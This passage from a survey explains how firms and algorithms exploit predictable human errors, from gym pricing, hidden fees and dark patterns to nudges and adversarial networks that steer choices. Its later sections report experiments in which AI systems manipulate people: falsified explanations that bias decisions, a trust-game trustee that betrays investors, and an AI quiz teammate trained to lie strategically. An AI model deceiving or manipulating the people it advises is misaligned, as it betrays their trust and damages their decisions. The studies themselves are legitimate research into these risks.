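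Mercier's argument implies that a seller would gain little by telling a shopper things she has reason to doubt, and would do better to rearrange the shelf silently or repeat what she already believes. Mercier's critic would expect the second method to work well, because a good model of the shopper would show which falsehoods she already finds plausible. Evidence from mass advertising can't settle this disagreement, since advertisers send much the same message to millions of people. Experiments with conversational AI are a more direct test because the AI can fit its message to one listener.

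## Firms that profit from customers' predictable mistakes, from 1999

The shopkeeper who stocked misleading pairs of kettles did so deliberately, but *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) argues that competition can produce the same kind of selection without anyone intending to mislead. Other legal scholars had asked how biases affect consumers, but Hanson and Kysar thought it more important to ask how those biases change what firms do. A manufacturer gains when buyers underestimate the risks of its product, so it has an incentive to encourage that mistake.

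Suppose ten shops use different price endings, and the one that charges $9.99 sells the most because customers see that price as closer to $9 than to $10. Its owner opens more branches, and the other owners copy him or close. Eventually nearly every price ends in 99 cents, even if no owner has heard of the bias. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) gives the $9.99 price as an example of what Hanson and Kysar called "market manipulation". In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar collected evidence of it from supermarkets, petrol stations and especially cigarette marketing.

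If they are right, firms will find people's systematic errors even when nobody sets out to predict them. But competing firms might return the money they make from these errors through lower prices, and economists have since tried to work out when this happens.

### Paying not to go to the gym

In 2004 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out how a firm should price its services when customers overrate their self-control. They distinguished sophisticated customers, who foresee their own lapses, from naive ones, who do not. A gym visit takes effort today and brings benefits later, so naive customers expect to go more often than they will. The gym earns most by charging them a high flat fee and making each visit cheap or free. Borrowing on a credit card is pleasant today and costly later, so naive customers expect to borrow less than they will. The bank earns most by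 giving them the card for free and charging a lot for borrowing.

Suppose a gym spends $3 on each visit and sells single visits for $10 or a month of unlimited visits for $80. A woman who expects to go ten times buys the month to save $20, but goes only four times. The gym earns $68 from her. If she had predicted this correctly, she would have bought four single visits and the gym would have earned $28, so her exploitability is $40 a month.

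DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied the attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Among the minority whose employers did not subsidise their membership, people who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit, and 80% of these monthly members would have saved money with the pass. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of about $600 of the $1,400 they paid.

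Members also overestimated how promptly they would cancel. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one cost less per month and expired at the end of its term. Monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the cancellation. At $70 a month, that delay cost the member more than $160.

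Members predicted 9.5 visits a month, but the average was 4.17. A sophisticated person might buy unlimited visits to make herself go more often, and others may dislike paying at the door, but such people should still know roughly how often they go. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the other findings, but not the gap between predicted and actual visits.

Some members did learn. Average attendance among members on annual contracts was 27% higher in their second year, probably because many who seldom went had not renewed. A later study by Mattia Nardotto found that experience did little to improve people's choice of gym contract. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, report that his subjects also overestimated how often they had gone, which would make the mistake hard to notice.

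The clubs offered everyone roughly the same options, including the cheaper pass, and didn't need to predict which customers would stay at home.

### The hidden extra

Gym members can see all the prices, but Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) examines what happens when firms hide one. Many economists expected competition to expose hidden prices, because a rival could win customers by advertising its full price.

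Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel also sells extras, such as parking and phone calls, for $40. These cost nothing to provide, and the hotel leaves them out of its advertisements. Half the guests are naive and don't think about extras when they book. The other half are sophisticated and avoid them by taking a taxi or bringing their own phone, which takes $10 worth of effort. The hotel earns an average of $20 per guest from extras, so competition with similar hotels pushes its room price down to $80.

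A rival now opens with a room at $100 and free extras, and tells everyone about the first hotel's charges.

| | First hotel | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guest | $80 + $40 = $120 | $100 |
| Sophisticated guest | $80 + $10 of effort = $90 | $100 |

A naive guest who hears the warning becomes a sophisticated one. She could save $20 by moving to the rival, but she saves $30 by staying where she is and avoiding the extras. The rival therefore wins no customers with the warning it paid for, and would win none even if advertising were free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The first hotel can't get rid of its sophisticated guests, because any room price that put them off would put off the naive guests too.

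The arrangement works only if enough guests are naive. If the hotel charged $10 for extras, sophisticated guests would buy them too, and the hotel would earn $10 per guest. At $40, only naive guests buy them, so the hotel earns more than $10 per guest only if more than a quarter of guests are naive. In general, the naive share must exceed *e*/*p*, where *e* is the cost of avoiding the extra and *p* is the most the hotel can charge for it.

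In this example the hotel makes no profit. Each naive guest pays $20 more than her room costs the hotel, and each sophisticated guest pays $20 less, though the effort of avoiding the extras offsets half of that gain. Naive guests lose money because of a predictable mistake, but it goes to the sophisticated guests. If all the guests were naive, the room price would fall to $60 and each would pay $100 in total.

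Heidhues and colleagues explain how firms can profit from customers' mistakes despite competition. Suppose a bank account costs $20 a year to run and each ordinary customer pays $90 in unexpected fees. Competition should lead banks to pay people $70 to open an account. But then people with no use for an account would open one, take the $70 and avoid the fees. Banks may therefore offer free accounts but not pay people to open them, and so make $70 a year from each ordinary customer.

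Customers who keep paying a hidden charge may learn to avoid it, and Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Suppose prices are the same as before, half the customers are naive, and each customer faces the charge ten times. The firm can still profit from hiding the charge if naive customers pay it more than five times before they learn. Bank customers do pay fewer such fees the longer they have had an account. But as with noise traders, the practice may survive after individuals stop losing money, because new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect each fee to have a life cycle.

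*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) summarises two sets of experiments on eBay in which buyers neglected part of the price. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions with different shipping charges. The seller took in an average of $7.54 per sale with free shipping, and $10.14 including the charge when shipping was $3.99. Buyers who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids by $3.99, but they lowered them by about $1.39. In later auctions of iPods, raising the shipping charge by $1 raised revenue by $1.13 if the charge appeared only at checkout. If it appeared at the top of the page, revenue rose by 66 cents, so buyers allowed for more of the charge when it was disclosed but still not all of it.

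Most people fall somewhere between the naive guest and the sophisticated one. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2025) models customers who try to guess hidden charges from the advertised price, each with their own imperfect theory. Add-on charges are lower in this market than in one where customers guess correctly, but the total price is higher, so a fall in hidden fees doesn't prove that customers are paying less.

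### Loans for people who expect to repay on time

Borrowers can read every term of a contract and still misjudge what they will pay if they misjudge their own self-control. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) show in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* that even a small error about their self-control is enough.

In a simplified version of their model, a borrower must pay either $100 on a certain day or $140 a month later. When she signs the contract, she thinks that on that day she will count each dollar she would pay a month later as 80 cents. She expects the late payment to feel like $112, so she plans to pay the $100. When the day comes, she counts each later dollar as only 70 cents. The late payment now feels like $98, so she puts it off and pays $40 more than she planned.

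Suppose she had known herself much better and expected to count the later dollar as 71 cents. The lender could then raise the late payment to $142. She would expect it to feel like about $101, but on the day it would feel like about $99, so she would again plan to pay on time and then delay. If she had predicted 70 cents exactly, she would have foreseen the delay and could have looked for a different loan. The penalty depends on how impatient she is, and hardly at all on how badly she underestimates her impatience.

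The lender doesn't have to know which borrowers are naive. Another customer who expects to count the later dollar as 80 cents, and really does, will sign the first contract and pay $100 on time. The two look identical when they apply, and only their later behaviour separates them. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that real contracts had similar terms. Many credit cards charged no interest if the customer paid the whole bill, but charged interest on every purchase if she left even $1 unpaid. (American rules of 2008 and 2009 restricted some of these penalties.)

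Lenders in this model compete until they make no profit, and they return the penalties to borrowers as bigger loans. At an interest rate of zero, a borrower who will repay $140 receives $140. She loses no money overall, but she expected to repay only $100 and wouldn't have taken on the debt if she had known its cost. She also repays it later than she would have chosen beforehand.

### When competition protects people

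Competition sometimes makes even a ridiculous mistake harmless. In Laibson's example, a man believes that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. If many shops sell apples, he pays the normal price. But if he believes that only one farmer's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the farmer could charge him everything he has.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that competitive markets prevent Dutch books, which are series of trades that leave a person with strictly less than they started with. The result holds even if people have inconsistent preferences over time, and whatever they believe about their own future behaviour.

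Laibson illustrates the theorem with a woman who has three units of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. Today she cares equally about the two later days, so she wants the same amount of food on each. When tomorrow comes, she will care twice as much about that day as about the next and will want to undo the change, but she doesn't foresee this. The table shows what she has left when one trader makes her take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when many traders compete.

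| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader takes food from her on all three days. Competing traders must offer her the market price each time, so she makes two pointless trades and ends up with what she started with.

The customer in Laibson and Yariv's model is safe because she can see the price of each trade and take it to any trader, including the second trade, which she didn't expect to make. The hotel guest can shop around only when she books. When she later wants to park, she has to deal with that hotel, at a price she never considered. The borrower sees every price, but her contract prevents her from switching lenders cheaply. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that if she could refinance without a fee in their three-period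 model, she would never repay more than she expected. The results differ mainly because Laibson and Yariv assume that competition continues after the first deal, while the other models assume it stops once the customer has signed or checked in. Real borrowers may keep putting off refinancing even when it is free, though.

The theorem needs other conditions too. An earlier version, *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), found that trading costs make Dutch books possible again, but only against people who mispredict their own behaviour. The 2007 proof also assumes that how much people value food on one day doesn't depend on what they ate on another. Without this assumption, a person whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump, according to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*.

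Avoiding a Dutch book also gives a person only modest protection. If the woman had started with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading would again have left her with 3, 2 and 1. She would still have six units in all, but on each of the three days she would prefer the plan she started with. Laibson finds the same result for a sophisticated person, who foresees everything she will do.

### Screens that steer people

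Online firms can test on thousands of people what Hanson and Kysar's shops discovered by accident. In an *A/B test*, a company shows different versions of a page to random groups of visitors and compares the results. The designer Harry Brignull observes in his book chapter *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* (Deceptive Design) that firms tend to adopt the more profitable version with little discussion, whether or not users understand what they have agreed to.

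Small changes in how a choice is presented can have large effects. Chile's consumer protection agency showed more than 70,000 people different screens asking whether a website could track them. The share who rejected tracking was 86 percentage points higher when it was off by default than when it was on by default. Adding an unattractive option can also help to sell another one. The psychologist Dan Ariely asked 100 students to choose between a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125, and 32 chose the second. When he offered another 100 students a third option, print alone for $125, nobody took it, but 84 chose print and web. If the students had been buying, the third option would have raised revenue by 43%.

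In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of *dark patterns*, screen designs that confuse or pressure users. In their first experiment, they offered about 2,000 American adults a data protection service that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted.

A second group saw a mild dark pattern. The screen recommended accepting, and to decline, people had to click through to other options, state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group saw an aggressive version, in which people who kept refusing also had to wait through pages of information about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 41.9% accepted.

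Aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but mild ones caused no such backlash, so a firm that wants to keep its customers may do better with those. Less educated people were more likely to give in to the mild ones. When dark patterns were in use, a higher monthly fee made no real difference to how many people accepted.

In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Emotive wording and claims that other people were signing up had a moderate effect, and messages urging people to act at once had no effect. Brignull's chapter describes scarcity as a very powerful influence on buyers, so a designer who relied on general psychology might have chosen the urgent messages, and an A/B test would have shown that they didn't work.

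Neither experiment charged anyone. Some of those who accepted might have cancelled before the first payment, though the gym members' behavior suggests many would have been slow to do so.

Such a test would need only about 110 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the plain screen and the mild dark pattern. Detecting an improvement from 11.3% to 11.8% would take about 64,000 per version. A large website can therefore find small weaknesses that a corner shop would never notice, without knowing anything about any individual visitor.

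### What firms gain by knowing the individual

A firm that can tell naive customers from sophisticated ones can offer them different terms. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a bank without competitors whose naive customers overdraw their accounts by $2 more than they intend. If the bank raises its overdraft fee, it earns more from their mistakes, but customers use overdrafts less and will pay less for the account. If it has to charge everyone the same fee, the most profitable fee is 2*α* dollars per dollar overdrawn, where *α* is the share of naive customers. When half are naive, it charges $1 per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer ends up $2 worse off than if she had no account. If it can identify the naive customers, it charges them $2 per dollar overdrawn, and each ends up $4 worse off.

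In their formulas, having naive customers earns the bank an extra 2*α*² dollars per customer if it can't tell who is naive, and 2*α* dollars if it can. When half are naive, that is 50 cents and $1, so knowing who is naive doubles the gain. When only one in ten is naive, it is 2 cents and 20 cents, a tenfold difference. The rarer a mistake is, the more a firm gains, proportionally, from knowing who makes it. A firm can exploit an error that most people share by trial and error on crowds, but a fee aimed at an unusual weakness puts off too many other customers unless the firm can charge it only to people with that weakness.

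Competition wouldn't remove the overdraft fee in this example, because naive customers ignore it when they choose a bank. Heidhues and Kőszegi think it likely that firms use information about naivety in this way, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. The closest evidence Laibson describes is Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar's study of credit card offers sent by post. Card issuers sent less educated people offers with lower introductory rates but much higher late fees and over-limit fees. Education is a crude guide to who will pay late, so the issuers were targeting a group rather than modelling each person.

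More is known about *personalised pricing*, in which a seller charges each customer according to what they seem willing to pay. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied it in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), using an experiment in which the recruitment website ZipRecruiter quoted random prices to new business customers. The best single price would have raised profit by 55% over the company's existing price, and fitting the price to each customer's characteristics would have raised it by a further 19%. Most of the gain therefore came from testing prices on customers as a group. Over 60% of customers would have paid less under personalised prices than under the best single price, but customers as a whole would have been worse off. These customers were also businesses, and a business that pays a high price for something worth even more to it isn't making a mistake.

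Firms can charge people different prices without personalising them. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, was showing shoppers prices that differed by up to 23% for the same item at the same shop. Instacart replied that the differences came from random tests that did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. If its account is accurate, the company was learning how shoppers in general respond to prices.

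Customers who know that a seller is studying them can also mislead the seller. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rich customer who buys a cheap water bottle so that the shop won't charge her more for other things. Suppose half the buyers value a product at $16 and half at $10. A seller who ignores their earlier purchases earns the most by charging everyone $10. If the seller always uses those purchases to set prices, the richer buyers will disguise themselves whenever the disguise costs them less than the $6 they save. If it costs each of them $2 and the seller $1 in lost sales of better bottles, they all do it. The seller still charges everyone $10, but earns an average of only $9.50 per buyer after the lost sales.

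The seller would do better if he credibly promised to track only a third of buyers. Richer buyers would then gain nothing by disguising themselves, and he would earn $11 per buyer. In this model, the seller profits from tracking people only if he limits it. But the model assumes that buyers know how often he tracks them and how he will use the information. A shopper who doesn't know that a seller is watching has no reason to disguise herself, so she will buy the bottle she likes.

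## From nudges to machines trained to steer choices, from 2008

In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed steering people for their own good by using the predictable errors that firms exploit for profit. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one much more expensive. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Several governments set up teams to design nudges, and researchers have run hundreds of trials. An adversary can use the same techniques, so the trials give a rough idea of how much a small change in presentation affects people's choices.

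### How large nudges are

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled this evidence in a meta-analysis. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, it covered more than 200 studies and over 440 effects, and the average effect was *d* = 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person who received the nudge would score higher than one who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

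Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect, and Mertens and colleagues had reported a moderate bias of this kind. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for it with a different method. The average effect fell to *d* = 0.04, meaning that a randomly chosen person who was nudged would score higher than one who wasn't about 51% of the time. They concluded that no evidence for nudging remained. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' interpretation of the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

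In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American nudge teams. The teams' trials covered 23 million people and had not been selected for publication. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the teams' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

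Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who claim a benefit from 20% to 21.4%, and researchers test it on 200 people, with another 200 for comparison. In groups this small, chance often produces a gap of several points, so the result counts as statistically significant only if the gap is about 8 points or more. If journals accept only significant results, every published trial of the letter will report an effect more than five times its true size.

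An average near zero can still include some strong techniques. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated an effect of *d* = 0.58 for defaults and 0.67 for making an option inconvenient. Those estimates come from 14 and five results respectively and have wide margins of error, but they fit the dark pattern experiments, in which making it harder to refuse worked well. A firm that runs A/B tests can also try many nudges and keep the best, and even a gain of 1.4 percentage points adds 14,000 customers per million people who see the screen.

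### A hundred choices between two buttons

Most nudges act once and are the same for everyone. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to steer people through a long series of choices. They wanted to know whether designers would do better using a mathematical model of human choice, an approach they called choice engineering, or general psychological principles.

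The player chooses 100 times between two buttons and earns a cent whenever the button she presses carries a reward. She never finds out what the other button would have paid. The designer has to put exactly 25 rewards on each button and tries to make her press one button, the target, as often as possible. In the competition's static track, designers fixed the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each reward based on the player's earlier choices.

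Neither button is better overall. A player who always presses the same one earns 25 cents, and one who tosses a coin earns the same on average. The player who tosses a coin also presses the target half the time whatever the designer does, so the adversary has no advantage, as in matching pennies.

Designers can steer other players because people learn only from the button they press. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with *Q-learning*, a simple model of learning from rewards. The player keeps an estimate *Q* of what each button pays and usually presses the one with the higher estimate. After each press she updates that button's estimate:

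new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*r* − old *Q*),

where *r* is the reward and *α* is how fast she learns. If her estimate is 0.4 cents and *α* is 0.25, a win raises it to 0.55 and a miss lowers it to 0.3. Her estimate for the other button stays where it was, so a reward that she misses there might as well not exist.

A designer without a model of the player might put all the target button's rewards at the start and all the other button's rewards at the end, hoping that early rewards create a lasting preference. With a model, the designer can test schedules on simulated players to search for a better one among the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. Dan and Loewenstein tested both approaches on simulated Q-learners.

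| How the designer chose the schedule | Target presses, fixed schedule | Target presses, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 55% | – |
| Correct model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model of the player | 53% | 52% |

The wrong model was CATIE, which combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice, following trends and exploring. A designer who relied on CATIE against Q-learners did worse than one who had no model.

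### Who won the competition

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective, ahead of those based on Q-learning or intuition.

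That is true only of the static track. The CATIE schedule won there, but a schedule that the neuroscientists Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem designed by intuition reached about 64%. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Behind RaCaS*, their account of their entries. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their dynamic-track program, RaCaS, got players to press the target 69.8% of the time. That was about five points more than the winning static schedule and better than every other entry in either track.

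The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried out early schedules and kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem guessed that people like to follow a pattern even when it brings them nothing extra. Their program works as follows:

1. At first, every second press of the target wins.
2. The gap then slowly widens, until only every fifth press wins, and later narrows again. A player who keeps pressing the target can always find the new pattern.
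3. If she tries the other button, the pattern stops. It resumes only once she has gone back to the target.
4. The program places the other button's rewards at moments when she is about to win on the target, so she is unlikely to find them. It leaves the rest for the last few rounds.

Players facing RaCaS won about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have won by tossing a coin. The few who divided their presses fairly evenly between the buttons won 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6. Players facing the other entries typically earned 3 to 5 cents more than those facing RaCaS. The designer got about 20 more presses of the target per 100 than it would have from someone tossing a coin.

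The bias kept growing through most of the 100 rounds, so players weren't seeing through the scheme as they played. But they had little to learn from, because they never saw the rewards they missed, and many of those rewards became easy to find only when the game was nearly over. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether players liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control or the lower risk. Hiding the other button's rewards would also have made the target look better to someone with no interest in patterns.

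### Training one machine on people and another on the machine

RaCaS depended on a good guess about people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already built an adversary for the same task that needed no such guess. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took records of 484 people playing the two-button game with no adaptive adversary.
2. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. The network updates an internal state after every round, which serves as a summary of the player's history.
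3. They froze this network and used it as a stand-in for people. A second program, the adversary, practised on it by trial and error, and scored a point each time the network chose the target. Practising on real people would have taken far too long.
4. They let the adversary play against 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its internal state to decide where to put the next rewards.

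People chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary learned its tactics on its own. It began with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally, which kept people pressing while saving rewards for later. Once a player had settled on the target, it used up the other button's rewards when she wouldn't see them. If she switched buttons, it briefly increased the target's rewards.

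The adversary used a different trick on simulated players who tended to alternate. After trying the other button once and winning nothing, such a player usually went back to the target on the next round, so the adversary put a reward on the other button in that round.

The imitating network was tiny, with ten units for this game, eight for the second experiment and three for the third, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplementary information. Like Shannon's machine, which had 16 bits of memory, it shows that a very small predictor may be enough to find habits that most people share.

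The adversary did better against the network, which chose the target 76.4% of the time, than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training records. They also warn that, more generally, an adversary pushes people into situations the records never covered, where the network's predictions may be poor. Records of ordinary behaviour therefore give an adversary only part of the modelling power it needs.

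Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learners, which it steered to the target about 73% of the time. They then swapped the two adversaries' opponents. The adversary trained on people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learners, and the one trained on Q-learners succeeded 58.1% of the time against the network that imitated people. Both adversaries had complete control over the rewards throughout, so the drop came from using the wrong model. The swap was tested only in simulation, without real people.

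### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second experiment, people saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for nine-tenths of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary was more limited than in the first experiment. It could choose only the order of the shapes, and couldn't change how many of each kind appeared or see how anyone responded.

The adversary trained on a network that imitated 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. Those people had made more mistakes on the rare shapes as time went on, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It still had to spread them out, because people would have stayed alert through a short burst of them. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in random order, which is 23% more but only about two extra errors in 350 responses. The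 adversary gained a small advantage by controlling only the order, without observing the individual.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. If she sent all 20 units, the trustee received 60. She would then end the round with 30 if it returned half, or with nothing if it returned none.

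Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of a program to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible for itself and the other to make both sides' total earnings equal. They based both on the behaviour of 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. Those people had usually invested more after a generous repayment.

The profit-seeking version, which played 209 people, started with high repayments to win their trust, cut them sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage them. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness-seeking version. The fairness-seeking version, which played 155 people, also repaid generously at first to build trust, but later repaid roughly in proportion to what people sent. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about a third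 of the tripled 30, so that both sides had 20. It left the smallest gap between the two sides' earnings.

The same method can therefore help or exploit people, depending on the goal the designer sets. But both sides can gain because the tripling creates new money, so the trustee's profit doesn't measure the investor's loss. Unlike the button players, investors could also opt out by keeping their 20 units in every round. Swindlers have long used generous repayments followed by betrayal. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test their program against a simple rule of that kind, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the training added.

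### Insight against training

The button game allows such a comparison. The trained adversary reached 70% and RaCaS reached 69.8%, with the same number of rounds and rewards and with players from the same website. The two programs weren't compared in one experiment, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, RaCaS, which was based on two scientists' good idea about people, did about as well as a program that had practised hundreds of thousands of times. Both programs also hid the other button's rewards in much the same way.

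Another advantage of training is that it requires little understanding of people. Dezfouli and colleagues used one method for three different tasks, while RaCaS works only for the button task. Their method still needed new records of human behaviour for each task, although a model that predicted people's choices in many tasks could remove that need.

All these adversaries had a degree of control that few sellers have. In the button game, the program decided every reward, and the player had no other source of information and nowhere else to go. Players in both button experiments also had little reason to think carefully, since they received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward, and careful thought might have earned them only a few cents more. Someone choosing a mortgage has much more to gain by comparing options, and can ask a friend which one turned out well.

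The 100 choices also took place in a single session. The money-pump experimenters had brought the same people back, explained the trick and let them play the lotteries again, but neither of these experiments included such a follow-up. The results support the conditions on systematic errors, prediction and control, but provide little evidence about whether the bias would last.

### Changing what people look at

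An adversary may be able to choose what people see even if it can't decide what they earn. *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), by Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths, develops a mathematical theory of such nudges based on the resource-rational view of the mind. In the experiments, people chose between options whose features they had to uncover at a cost. The researchers modelled which features people would look at before deciding, then used the model to predict the effects of defaults, suggestions and highlighted information and to design nudges that led to better choices.

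Suppose a customer is comparing two phone contracts that differ in monthly price and cancellation fee. She doesn't look for the fee because, as with the unread phone bills, the effort of looking outweighs the average saving. A helpful designer who knows that the fees differ by $100 can print them next to the prices, so that she can see them with almost no effort. A seller with the same model could bury the fee just deep enough that she still doesn't look, so an inspector might see nothing unusual about the page.

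Image changes designed to fool image-recognition programs can also mislead people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that people who saw images for less than a tenth of a second made more errors when the images had been altered in this way. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. Even when each colour value had changed by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the changes influenced, for example, which of two pictures people said looked more like a cat. The effects were small, but the researchers hadn't needed any records of human behaviour to produce them.

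### Explanations designed to mislead

Many people now make decisions with advice from an AI system, which may also explain its advice. In Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the adversary could change only the explanation. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was politically biased or toxic. For each case, they saw the AI's prediction and a score for how much each feature, such as age or a word in the text, contributed to it.

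Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. It predicted people's answers correctly 65% to 79% of the time. They then used it to find new scores that would push people towards answers the researchers had chosen. In the reoffending task, for example, they tried to make people say that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The new scores still had to point to the AI's prediction, but they no longer described how the AI had reached it.

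The false explanations made decisions less fair in the income and reoffending tasks by widening the gap between groups in how often people wrongly answered yes. In the political bias task, they widened the gap in how often people wrongly answered no. The evidence was weaker in the task on toxic texts. Participants rated the false explanations as no less transparent or useful than real ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

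An adversary may not need a model of people to mislead them this way. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a language model justify right and wrong answers to exam questions in various styles. 205 people then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In about two-thirds of cases they relied on the explanation, and they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

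The most convincing explanations of wrong answers sounded like a neutral expert and often cited sources or statistics. Flattery and emotional language generally worked less well. People also trusted wrong answers more on harder questions, where they had less knowledge to check them against. The researchers chose the styles from earlier work on trust and persuasion and did not train anything on these participants' responses.

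### An AI teammate that chooses when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, come closer to isolating the value of a better model by comparing two adversaries that did the same job with different models of people. They put 75 students into teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of a trivia quiz with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided a fixed number of points among the three students and the AI. The team scored the points its members had given to whoever was right, so it scored more when they knew whom to trust.

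For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score. If it lied too often, the students would stop giving it points, so it had to predict how each lie would affect their trust. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong in that round.

Thirteen teams faced an AI that predicted trust with a neural network trained on earlier data. Twelve faced one that used a formula from psychology, in which trust depends on how often a teammate has been right and wrong. The network predicted the students' behaviour more accurately. The attack based on the network lowered scores significantly, but the one based on the formula did not (*p* = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant.

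This suggests that better prediction made the adversary more harmful, even though both versions could only tell the truth or lie. But the versions also had slightly different goals, and the one with the formula planned to the end of the game while the one with the network looked five rounds ahead. With only 12 or 13 teams in each group, a few unusual teams could also have affected the result.

The students learned to distrust the AI. Under the more effective attack, they gave its answers fewer and fewer points as the game went on, but by then they had already lost much of their score because of it. They didn't learn to rely more on their best player. Musaffar and colleagues suspect the damage could be greater where people, unlike the students in the quiz, don't find out straight away who was right. Slow feedback would also hamper the adversary, because its model predicts trust from the record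 of who has been right.

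## How well data predict the individual, and what tailoring adds, from 2013

The AI teammate in the trivia quiz had only a few rounds to learn about the students. Online companies keep years of records about each customer. Since 2013, researchers have measured how much such records reveal and tested whether knowing more about a person makes it easier to change what that person does.

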